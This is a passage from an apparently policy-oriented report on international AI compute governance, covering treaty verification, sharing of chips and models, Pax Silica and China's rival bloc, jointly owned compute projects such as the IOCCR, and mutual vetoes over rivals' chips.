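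Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a war. A state that admits inspectors can therefore end up less safe, even if it is complying.

The information an AI inspection exposes depends on the rule being checked. Counting chips at declared sites reveals the location and size of data centres, which would help a rival choose targets, though intelligence agencies probably know most of that already. Records of what the chips computed could reveal training methods, military projects and customers' data. Training methods are especially hard to protect because an idea can fit in a few lines of text. Cankaya's group and others are trying to build auditing rooms that let out only a short answer in an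 agreed format. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which neither side has to trust any of the other's digital equipment. The system relies instead on repeated recomputation, cross-checks and physical monitoring.

Neither the auditor nor the operator can fully trust the other to supply the machines for rerunning jobs. The operator has to worry that the auditor's machines will leak its secrets, and the auditor can't be sure what program the operator's machines are running. Daley expects better technology to cause problems too, because tools that find more violations in a set of records can also extract more secrets from it. The inspected country may then release less information, and opponents of the treaty in the other country can point to the gaps and demand more inspections.

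Negotiators could follow the example of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and limit only what countries can verify without revealing too many secrets to each other. A compute treaty of this kind would limit the number of chips but not training or research.

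## Sharing chips, machine time and models

A limit on chips neither burdens nor benefits a country that has almost none. Many proposals therefore combine limits with access-sharing, in which countries that have compute give others chips, machine time, the use of models, research findings or money. These resources differ greatly in how useful they are, whether the supplier can take them back, and how much danger they spread.

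### What the recipient gets

A country that buys chips can train and run whatever it likes on them. The supplier can't easily get them back. It can refuse to sell more, but this reduces the country's share of the world's AI compute only slowly. The world's stock has been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a country that held 1% of it and could buy nothing more would have about 0.4% after one year and 0.15% after two. It could still use its old chips for everything it could before, including anything dangerous.

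Suppliers can keep more control by selling restricted chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes chips with slow connections to one another, which could run models for users but would be hard to combine into a large training cluster. Suppliers might export these to countries they wouldn't trust with ordinary chips. Belfield also describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party keeps renewing a signed certificate. A buyer of such chips owns the hardware but depends on the supplier almost as much as if they rented it.

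Renting machine time lets a country train its own models without building a data centre, but the owner of the machines can end the arrangement in a day. The owner can also see roughly how much computing the customer is doing, though not necessarily what for. The main danger is that a customer could use a foreign cloud to get around export controls or a training cap.

Using a finished model through its developer's servers is the cheapest way to get access to frontier AI, but that access is also the easiest to lose, because the developer can cut a customer off almost at once. The developer can also read what its customers type, which matters a lot to a foreign ministry or an army. Hosting the model does let the developer keep its safeguards in place and look for misuse.

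Nobody can take back a research finding. A method that cuts the compute needed for training to a third makes everyone's chips three times as useful, so it leaves a 15-to-one ratio between two countries unchanged. It helps the weaker country reach a given level of capability sooner, but does the same for a criminal group or a hidden project, and it makes any training cap too loose. (Plan A would publish AI research anyway, and would rely on other controls to contain the danger.)

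Income from AI is the safest thing to share, but it is also the least direct substitute for compute. A government could spend its share of AI profits on schools or hospitals, or on chips if it could find a seller. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s, not including the cost of buildings and electricity. Export controls can stop a country from buying chips even if it has the money.

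| What the supplier shares | What the recipient can do | Can the supplier take it back? | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Train and run its own models | Not easily, but it can refuse replacements | Secret training, resale |
| Machine time | Train and run models on rented hardware | Yes, almost at once | Evasion of export controls and caps |
| Use of a finished model | Use AI it couldn't build | Yes, almost at once | Misuse, copying of the model's answers to train another |
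| Research findings | Get more from its own chips | No | Cheaper training for everyone, including cheats |
| Income | Buy whatever is for sale | Future payments only | Little, unless it buys one of the others |

### Running a model without being able to copy it

The table lists no option between using a model on someone else's servers and owning a copy. If the United States let India use a powerful model on American servers, India would have no privacy and no guarantee that the service would continue. If India instead received the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), it could copy them, pass them on and retrain the model to drop its refusals.

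Controlled deployment is meant to avoid both problems. India would run the model privately in its own data centre, but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards. The developer would encrypt the weights and send them to sealed devices in India. It would send each device the key only after the device had proved that it was genuine and running the agreed software. Indian users would encrypt their questions so that only the device could read them. The device would answer the questions, but would block any attempt to export the weights or train the model further.

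A flexHEG could in principle do all of this, but it would be one of the device's hardest uses. Training a model in secret requires thousands of compromised chips, while stealing a model requires perhaps only one. Aarne and Petrie add that a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules on how a model may be used or retrained. The recipient state would have the devices in its own buildings and could use its own laboratories to try to tamper with them.

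The recipient has reason to be suspicious too. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a supplier might do the same to a sealed device. One of their proposals is that each bloc build the case that protects the other's chips, since each would want a case its rival couldn't open. They don't think this would work for the guarantee processor inside, because a hidden flaw in its licensing system could let one bloc shut down the other's chips. For the processor, they suggest a joint review in which the designers justify every choice, or a design from an open-source project.

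Privacy would also prevent the developer from reviewing chats, which is how AI companies find some misuse. The filters would have to run inside the device, and somebody would have to update them as users found ways around them. A developer that can force updates can probably also damage the service, but without forced updates the safeguards will go out of date.

The two sides would also have to agree on who can switch the model off. A supplier will want to be able to stop a recipient from using the model to design weapons, while a recipient will want to be sure that the supplier can't switch off a model its tax office relies on during a dispute over tariffs. An operating licence that any one of several states could renew would protect the recipient fairly well, but the developer's own government could no longer stop the model alone.

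### Why a duty to share needs a trusted holder

Aarne and Petrie list sharing leading models as one way to keep a balance of power. The timing of access matters to a rival as much as the model itself, because a company can use a new system in its own research for months before customers see it. If AI is speeding up AI research, those months may be the most valuable. A duty to share would therefore have to apply before the developer released the model or put it to serious use.

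If a developer gives a model's weights to its rivals, it permanently loses control of them. If it keeps the weights and promises access on a certain date, the rivals have to trust its promise, and it may find a reason to delay just when the model turns out to be unusually powerful. Alternatively, a trusted holder would receive the encrypted model when training ended and give all the parties controlled access at the same time.

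The holder could be an international agency, but a single agency with copies of every frontier model would be an extraordinary target for spies. States could instead divide the key among themselves. Belfield describes something similar for training, in which chips start a large run only after several parties approve it cryptographically. Suppose *n* states each hold a piece of the key and any *k* pieces unlock the model. Then *k* states acting together could steal it, and

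n − k + 1

states could block access to it. With five states and *k* = 3, theft and obstruction both take three. If *k* is 4, theft takes four states but any two can block access. If *k* is 5, every state has a veto, including the one whose company built the model, which defeats the purpose.

Even with a trusted holder, the developer could claim that training was still under way while using its own unfinished copy, which might be nearly as good as the final model. To detect this, inspectors would have to know what the developer's chips were doing, and the tools for checking that are much less mature than the tools for counting chips. A duty to share before release is therefore harder to enforce than it first appears, though it would still be useful against a developer that wanted to sell the model openly while withholding it from some countries.

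### Selling chips only to those who comply

Countries can also be offered access in exchange for accepting rules. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would set safety standards for frontier AI, check that countries applied them, and promote research and the sharing of benefits. To reinforce those standards, a Secure Chips Agreement would let countries that met them and tracked their chips buy as many of the most advanced chips as they wanted. Other countries' purchases would be restricted until they complied.

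Belfield would build this up in four phases. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and a place in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second phase would add a chain of custody, making the last recorded holder of a missing chip responsible for it. In the third, suppliers would build security features into new chips. They would refuse chips to countries outside the agency only in the fourth. The rules would affect very few electronics, because Belfield and his co-authors estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip.

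The threat depends on a few countries controlling supply. Belfield points out that between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods controlled by nuclear exporters, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The necessary companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so those five could run the agreement even if no other country helped at first. Chips also go out of date, which makes it hard for a country to stockpile them before breaking the rules.

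The strength of the threat to withhold new chips depends on the treaty's other terms. A country without new chips falls behind quickly if developers everywhere are racing, but if the treaty also stops the race with a tight training cap, old chips stay useful for much longer and the threat weakens. Under MIRI's draft, which would also restrict chip sales to countries outside the treaty, a thousand H100s could complete the largest permitted run in 12 days. New chips would mainly let a party run existing models for more people, which may not be valuable enough to persuade a government to admit foreign inspectors.

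Belfield discusses three objections to the agreement. Countries will try to smuggle chips, develop algorithms that need fewer of them, or build their own chip industry. States such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates may resent a club that decides who deserves chips. China may see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that export controls already create all these problems, and that the agreement would at least give China a way to get chips again.

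That reply is weaker now than when Belfield wrote. The United States has since allowed some H200 sales to China without requiring it to accept inspection of its frontier AI in return. China's delays over the imports suggest that it isn't very eager for the chips either. Offering chips may still persuade countries with no chip industry to protect, but most of those countries don't have frontier AI that causes concern.

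### What the nuclear bargains delivered

Belfield takes much of this from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agreed to help one another with equipment, materials and knowledge. Exporters could supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under inspection.

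The treaty delivered part of this. The IAEA's technical help programme covers cancer treatment, crop breeding and water supplies as well as reactors. But Article IV didn't entitle any country to a particular reactor at a particular price. Countries that wanted nuclear power mostly bought it through ordinary commercial deals between governments, and only about 30 operate nuclear power plants today. A promise to share AI "as fully as possible" could similarly bring useful small projects to many countries while only those that can pay get the expensive machines.

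India's case shows two ways that offering access in return for joining a treaty can fail. India, which never joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The leading exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls, and many countries that had joined the treaty then complained that exporters were withholding promised technology. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, which let India buy civilian nuclear technology while keeping its nuclear weapons and staying outside the treaty. The suppliers had strategic and commercial reasons for the exemption, and a chip cartel would be similarly tempted to exempt any large customer.

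The IAEA fuel bank is meant for countries that import reactor fuel and worry that their supplier will cut them off for political reasons. Such a country could enrich its own uranium, but an enrichment plant can also make material for a bomb. In 2010 the IAEA's board approved a reserve of low-enriched uranium that a country could buy if its normal supply failed and it was complying with inspections. Donors pledged about $150 million, and by the end of 2019 the bank had 90 tonnes of uranium at a plant in Kazakhstan, roughly enough for one large reactor's first full load.

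No country is known to have drawn on the bank, which makes its effect hard to judge. The commercial fuel market has been fairly reliable, and insurance can be useful without a claim, so the lack of use doesn't in itself mean the bank has failed. But the bank is too small to replace a big supplier for long, and it didn't persuade Iran to give up enrichment.

A compute bank would have an important disadvantage compared with the fuel bank, because stored chips become outdated and stored uranium does not. A reserve of 200,000 H100e would have been 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and at the recent rate of growth it would be 0.15% two years later. The chips would also have cost about $6 billion, 40 times as much as the fuel bank, and no sensible operator would leave that much hardware idle. It might be better for several cloud companies in different countries to promise to provide a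 fraction of their current machines in an emergency, though each would be subject to its own government's orders.

### The United Nations and public machines

The United Nations has treated access mainly as a development issue. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund that would use money and in-kind contributions partly to give developers in poorer countries shared computing resources. That year the General Assembly adopted two resolutions, one sponsored by the United States and the other by China, that called for help with AI for developing countries. Secretary-General António Guterres later set a target of $3 billion for a fund.

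If the fund spent all $3 billion on H100s at the 2025 price, it could buy about 96,000, or 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of that year. Google alone owned about 50 times that amount. The fund would also have to pay for training, data and electricity, so it would buy far fewer. Those chips could still make a big difference to universities and small companies in countries that have almost none, but they would not noticeably reduce concentration. Contributions are also voluntary, so donors could stop paying.

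Some governments have bought supercomputers and share time on them. The European Union's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, helped pay for JUPITER, which opened in Germany in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 speed. Scientists and companies apply for time on it, and the partnership gives smaller firms access to several of its machines on favourable terms. JUPITER is one of Europe's largest public computers, but it has only 0.12% of the world's AI compute. Repeating the Grok 4 training run would take the whole machine eight months at 50% utilisation.

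Public machines do reduce dependence in one way. European officials decide who gets time on JUPITER, and no American company can cancel a researcher's account. They still need American-designed chips to replace it. (Where several states pay for a machine together, they must also agree on how to own and govern it.)

### Pax Silica

The most active access scheme in late 2026 is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories of the scheme's declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The EU joined in June 2026, according to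 the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

By August the Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories, by ITIF's count, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the membership at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Some of the confusion arises because a country can support the general statement on AI opportunity without joining the supply-chain group.

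The declaration's promise of access is weak. In a copy on the Lithuanian government's website, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The full stack would include chips, data centres and models, but the text doesn't define a trusted partner or oblige anyone to sell anything. Bean reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

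On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the State Department's list of signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Netherlands and Taiwan are not on it, though both control essential steps in chipmaking.

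The new declaration is mostly about protecting sensitive technologies, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks. The signatories recognise the value of "mutually beneficial access" to new technology and propose five working groups on policy, adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and security. The State Department's account does not mention any amount of chips or machine time that a signatory must provide.

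Funding has been slow to arrive. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that Congress had appropriated any of it. The department also proposed spending up to $50 million on a system that would use cryptographic records of shipments to check cargo, starting in Panama. This wouldn't give Panama any compute, though it might help catch smuggled chips.

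Some members may get data centres on their territory. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that a technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields is planned in the Philippines, and that tens of thousands of people have protested against it. Hosting brings jobs and perhaps some legal control over the machines, but it doesn't determine who may use them.

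### China's organisation and the warning against joining both

China has built a rival framework, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries founded it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and it had 38 members by mid-August, according to Stanciuc (2026), *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. At the accompanying summit, President Xi Jinping argued that no single country should monopolise AI. In a position paper published a week later for a UN meeting, China argued that every country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology.

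This appeals to countries that fear dependence on the United States, but the right to choose a path does not give them chips, and Chinese companies are short of advanced chips themselves. China has more to offer in open models, which other countries can download and run if they have the hardware. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's state science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, called the American group an "exclusive small circle" that would raise costs and slow innovation.

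Stanciuc reports that the US government was drafting a letter in August to tell 35 countries that they couldn't belong to both the American and Chinese camps. At least one country, Kazakhstan, had not chosen between them by the autumn. In November, Kemelova (2026) still described its partnerships as dual in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*. Kazakhstan joined both groups because it needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

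### Less concentration or more dependence

Sharing compute within a bloc can reduce its concentration by location without reducing its concentration by company headquarters. Suppose American companies moved a tenth of the world's compute from the United States to data centres in ten partner countries. By location, the American share would fall from 72% to 62%, and the Herfindahl index from about 0.53 to 0.40. The index by headquarters would stay at 0.61. If the partners' own companies bought those chips instead, it would fall to about 0.47. So far, Pax Silica's published terms don't commit the United States to either arrangement.

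Even partners that own their chips would need American permission for the next generation. How much this worries them depends on what they could withhold from the United States. The Netherlands has ASML, Japan and South Korea supply materials and memory, and cutting these countries off would hurt America's own chip industry. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Europe wastes some of this bargaining power because it has no cohesive semiconductor policy. The Philippines and Kazakhstan have minerals and land, which are easier to replace.

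For countries like these, the best protection is probably a second supplier. A government that can turn to China will get better terms from the United States, and vice versa, even if it never switches. Washington's reported warning would remove that option. If both powers insisted on exclusive membership, partners might get more compute than they have now but depend more on whoever supplied it.

The same competition makes access less useful as a reward for following safety rules. A state that lost its American chips for breaking the rules could ask China for replacements. Chinese companies own roughly a million H100e, so 10,000 for a small ally would be only 1% of that. Those chips could run many public services, but they would be far too few to compete at the frontier. Even without China's help, Belfield's agreement could therefore hold back an ambitious developer, at least while Chinese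 chips are scarce, but it would do little to stop a small state from ignoring the rules.

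## Jointly owned compute

A government that grants access to AI can also withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced model, Mythos, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Washington later lifted the order. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and had not seriously considered the effect on allies. Abecassis and colleagues had warned of such a cut-off in November 2025.

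Joint ownership is meant to prevent the concentration of compute by putting it under the control of several states. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other advanced AI development.

Three later designs are more detailed. The Oxford blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues, is for middle powers working without the United States or China. Haydn Belfield's allied partnership would join the United States with friendly democracies and private companies. A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would eventually include both the United States and China and hold most frontier compute in a few monitored sites.

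| | Oxford blueprint | US-led allied partnership | IOCCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Middle powers, with no fixed list | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, some European allies | Any willing states at first, later the United States and China |
| Funding | Members give money, machines, data or staff | Allied governments, technology companies and large investors | States put existing data centres under its authority |
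| Size | Smaller than the leading American companies | Would eventually absorb their frontier projects | Most of the world's frontier compute |
| Voting | Left to the founders | US government decides after consulting allies | Strong executive, but a large minority of members can halt work |
| Sites | A few, spread over member countries | In the United States | One or very few, far from cities |
| Who may use the results | Members, probably under licence | United States first, then allies | Members, for approved and monitored uses |

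### Who pays and who decides

Under the Oxford blueprint, members' access to the models could depend on how much they contributed. Abecassis and colleagues want governments to oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its managers, because lengthy efforts to reach consensus have slowed earlier international projects. They don't prescribe a voting rule.

Leicht describes a similar project in more detail. A company-like body would build the models, and each government would appoint a "project czar" of roughly ministerial rank to deal with it. The public would own this body, as European governments once owned much of the aircraft maker Airbus, and a state that left early would lose its stake. Other countries could pay for access one tier below members' access but wouldn't get full voting rights.

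In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield considers deciding by unanimity, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted by contribution. He worries that each could lead to gridlock or let the allies outvote the US. He therefore expects the US government to make the decisions, while allies could raise objections or leave.

Threatening to leave would give an ally little bargaining power once the machines were running. They would be on American soil, protected by American security agencies, so an ally that left would lose its access and the project would carry on. As a precedent, Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the atomic bomb after the war. Allies would have more bargaining power before they joined, because they provide essential parts of the chip supply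 chain. Even then, Belfield doubts that Japan or South Korea could defy the United States, which they rely on for defence against China.

Belfield also argues that a joint project would frighten rivals less than a purely American one, since it would be hard to secretly persuade several allies to support a surprise attack. This argument holds only if the allies have the power to refuse, and allies whom Washington merely consults have little of it. The partnership would also exclude China and buy the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively. It could make America's allies less dependent, but it would widen the gap between the United States and China.

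The IOCCR would have an executive with considerable freedom to act. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. As the situation stabilised, states would get back more compute under quotas based on population and need. A quota based only on population would cut the American share from 72% to about 4%. Need could justify a higher share, but an American government seems unlikely to accept a cut close to that size while the country leads.

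### How earlier pools differed

Advocates of joint AI projects often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that twelve states founded in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each. They have funded its accelerators one at a time, each bigger than the last. Belfield proposes building AI compute in similar stages, starting with a pilot cluster and letting the partners decide every year or two whether to build a larger one.

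CERN is a poor model for a project with military value. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so no member loses anything when another learns them. A frontier model may be useful against other states, which gives members a reason to keep it secret and to argue over who uses it first. Belfield notes that protecting against state spies can mean intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and citizenship requirements, which would make it harder to hire the foreign researchers a multinational project depends on.

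ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, shows the danger of having members contribute parts rather than money. Its members signed the agreement in 2006 and divided the manufacture of the parts among themselves, and the reactor is now due to begin research in 2034. Shared manufacture is only one cause of the delay, but even an AI project that moved five times as fast would take more than five years, and several generations of chips would come out in that time.

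The satellite organisation Intelsat is a more encouraging example because its leading member gave up some control. An American company held about 61% of Intelsat when it began in 1964, but a later agreement capped any member's vote at 40%. The United States could accept this more easily because a shared telephone satellite didn't give any member the means to dominate the others.

The IOCCR's executive is modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries created. France proposed the Community in May 1950, the six states signed the treaty in April 1951, and its institutions were working by the summer of 1952. Governments that want to pool control of a strategic industry can evidently do so in just over two years.

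But the Community never owned the mines or steelworks. Companies went on running them under common rules, so its executive, the High Authority, had no coal or steel of its own to use against a member. It couldn't always control the industry either. When coal piled up unsold in 1959, the governments refused its request to impose production quotas. West Germany also had an unusual reason to join, since shared control replaced stricter Allied controls on its heavy industry, whereas the United States would be giving up control that it now has to itself.

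### Whether middle powers could reach the frontier

The Oxford blueprint rests on the claim that middle powers can jointly afford compute that none can afford alone. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that its cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They warn that such projections are unreliable. The training figures assume that costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the average since 2016. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also gives Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion, three times the $6.6 billion projected.

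The European Union plans to fund clusters of about the right size for 2026. Its "AI gigafactories" initiative is worth about €20 billion and aims for roughly 100,000 processors per site, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Abecassis and colleagues expected five sites by 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, so the budget would roughly cover five.

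Five such sites filled with Nvidia's GB300 chips would provide about 1.9 million H100e, by CSIS's conversion. OpenAI alone used almost that much at the end of 2025. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the five sites would hold about 1.4% of it at the end of 2027. They would need less than one gigawatt of power, while Stargate, a data-centre venture by OpenAI and its partners, aims for 10 gigawatts by 2029, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026).

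This much compute could still be enough to train a good model. Chinese companies had roughly a million H100e of their own, plus smuggled and rented chips, and were only about seven months behind American ones. A well-run European project with twice as many chips might do about as well, though it would start later and with less experienced teams.

Catching the leaders would cost far more, because a laboratory also needs compute for experiments, further training and the coding agents that speed up its own research. Based on the planned build-out of one major American laboratory, Leicht estimates that the project would need at least 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would cost $275 billion to $300 billion. He puts the project's total cost at about $500 billion over four years. Leicht stresses that these are rough guesses and that his chip and data-centre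 figures could be far off.

That is $125 billion a year, about 80 times CERN's budget. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the 2026 capital spending of five American companies at more than $700 billion and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match it dollar for dollar. A coalition wouldn't have to match it, because much of that money pays for serving customers. $125 billion is roughly half a percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members Leicht considers most likely. Rich countries could pay that if they thought their independence was at stake.

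A joint project may find it harder to get chips than money. Abecassis and colleagues assume that middle powers can keep buying advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. But the US government, which cut its allies off from Fable for security reasons, could also refuse to license 3 million chips for a foreign project to build something similar. Or it could draw members away one at a time with separate offers. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and asks whether Britain would turn down an offer of American data centres and an exemption from export controls.

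guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, would try a cheaper coalition first. Middle powers would bargain jointly for access to American models, using Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory, Canadian energy and other things the AI industry needs. This coalition could fall apart in the same way as Leicht's, but members would learn whether they could stick together before spending $500 billion. The Netherlands has found that ASML brings it more American pressure than influence, so it is uncertain how much better a group would do.

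Talent is also less of an advantage than the blueprint suggests. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people from those countries who now work in America, and the project would have to persuade them to move. Chips alone would not be enough either. The blueprint itself cites Meta as a company that had plenty of compute but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers.

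With the money Europe is now considering, middle powers could probably build a model some months behind the best. Reaching the frontier would take something like Leicht's budget and American permission to buy the chips, and staying there would cost more every year. Whether this is worth the money depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap stays small, a country can use open models and spend its money on adopting them, but if it becomes large, a project always seven months behind may offer little protection.

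### One holder in place of several

Pooling compute reduces concentration among countries by creating a new, larger holder. If the IOCCR controlled 80% of the world's compute, the Herfindahl index for owners would be at least 0.64, up from between 0.12 and 0.16 at the end of 2025. But if twenty members shared control of the organisation equally in practice, each would control 4% of the world's compute, and together they would add only 0.03 to the index. How concentrated the pool is therefore depends on whether its members can control it.

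Finke warns that a single global project could become powerful relative to any one member state. The IOCCR, for example, could punish a member by withholding its best models, then all advanced models and finally ordinary compute. A government that ran its tax office and hospitals on those models would hesitate to vote against the executive. The IOCCR would also have the sole right to conduct AI research above a compute threshold. That threshold would fall as algorithms improved, so the monopoly would cover more research over time.

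The argument for accepting this concentration of power in a joint body is that power will concentrate anyway. If automated research lets one developer leave all others behind, a body that answers to many states is better than a company or government that answers to few. If other developers can catch up, however, the IOCCR would replace several competing owners with an unnecessary monopoly, and a mistake in its models would affect every member at once. The Oxford blueprint mostly avoids this problem because it would add a developer alongside the existing ones. Belfield's partnership would face the full problem within the American bloc.

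Split custody is a possible safeguard that would stop any one state from copying a model on its own. But the organisation has to run its models to do its job, and once staff have unlocked one for defensive research, they could use it for something else. The IOCCR's rules would limit its use of advanced AI to a few purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences, but these are broad, and cyber-defence work in particular can look much like preparation for an attack. Members could require separate approval for each large job, though this would slow the work, and they would still need hardware or inspectors to detect unapproved jobs.

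Who can veto a project depends mostly on the voting rules. The IOCCR proposal gives the example of letting 30% of members switch off the organisation's compute. With twenty equal members, any six could stop a project, so it would continue only if at least fifteen tolerated it. Those fifteen could also use the organisation against the other five, who would be one vote short of stopping them. A lower threshold would protect small groups better but make obstruction easier. For example, a few states with a secret project could halt the shared one so that theirs could catch up.

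Weighting votes by compute would make matters worse, because the United States would have 72% of the votes if compute were counted by where the chips are located. It could stop any project alone, and the other members couldn't stop an American project even if they all voted together. Giving each member one vote would solve that problem, but it would let six very small states shut down most of the world's frontier AI. Capping each member's share of the votes at 40%, as Intelsat did, would be a compromise, although the largest member would still have a veto.

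Spreading the machines over several countries limits how much compute a host government could seize. If the IOCCR's 80% of the world's compute were split equally among four sites, a government that seized the site on its territory would get 20% of the world's compute, twice the share now in China. With ten sites, it would get 8%. But each site that runs the models needs a copy of them, so more sites would give thieves more places to steal them from. Training would also be slower. In an experiment Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. The IOCCR would instead gather its compute in one or very few places, which would make it easier to monitor but also easier to seize.

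The last safeguard is each member government's right to shut the machines down, by remote switch or, if it has the weapons, by attack. This would work only if the organisation couldn't disable the switches and members learned of an abuse in time. Inspectors from each member state would help, because governments would otherwise rely largely on the organisation's own reports. A shutdown wouldn't recover a model that someone had already copied. It would also interrupt every public service that ran on the same machines, so governments would probably wait for clear evidence of abuse. If AI was progressing rapidly, that evidence could come too late.

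## Giving each side the power to disable the other's compute

The members of a joint AI organisation could keep the right to switch off its machines. Rivals that own separate machines could hold a similar power over each other. This idea began in 2025 as a threat of sabotage. By July 2026 it had become a detailed treaty proposal, under which the United States and China would each build their new data centres where the other could easily destroy them.

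### Sabotage without a treaty

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to sabotage any rival's AI project that it thinks endangers its survival. This requires no agreement. The state might start by covertly disrupting training runs and, as a last resort, physically damage the data centres. If every major power expects this response, the threat should deter them all from seeking an AI monopoly. The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other would have launched its own.

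MAIM's proponents think the world is already close to this condition, but they think keeping it stable will require care. They want states to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

The threat works only if a state can stop the project in time:

time to detect + time to decide + time to disable < response window

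The response window is the time between the start of a breakout (a party's move to advance beyond what others will tolerate) and when its effects become decisive. A rival has months to find out and act if AI takes a year to go from automating research to military dominance, but probably has no chance if it takes a week.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that observing a rival's AI projects is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what it is computing, and without a treaty there are no inspectors to check. Each state also decides alone which projects it considers intolerable, so a rival could start one without realising it. Sabotage could also start a war between nuclear powers.

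### A veto built into the chips

Operating licences could let each side stop the other's chips without a cyberattack or missile strike. This would give each side the veto that Aarne and Petrie include in their list of balance-of-power guarantees. Each signed licence would let a chip run for a fixed period, and the chip would stop if a new licence didn't arrive before that period ended.

Under a mutual veto, American chips would need China's signature to renew their licences and Chinese chips would need America's, so either country could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. A looser rule that lets any one of several states renew a licence protects the chip's user, but it does not give each country this veto.

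The length of the licences determines how quickly a veto takes effect, because a state that stops signing has to wait for old licences to run out. If licences last 30 days and chips renew them on different days, half the rival's chips will still be running after 15 days. With one-day licences, half will stop within 12 hours. But then a broken network link or a lost signing key could shut down a country's AI services in a day, with no hostility on either side.

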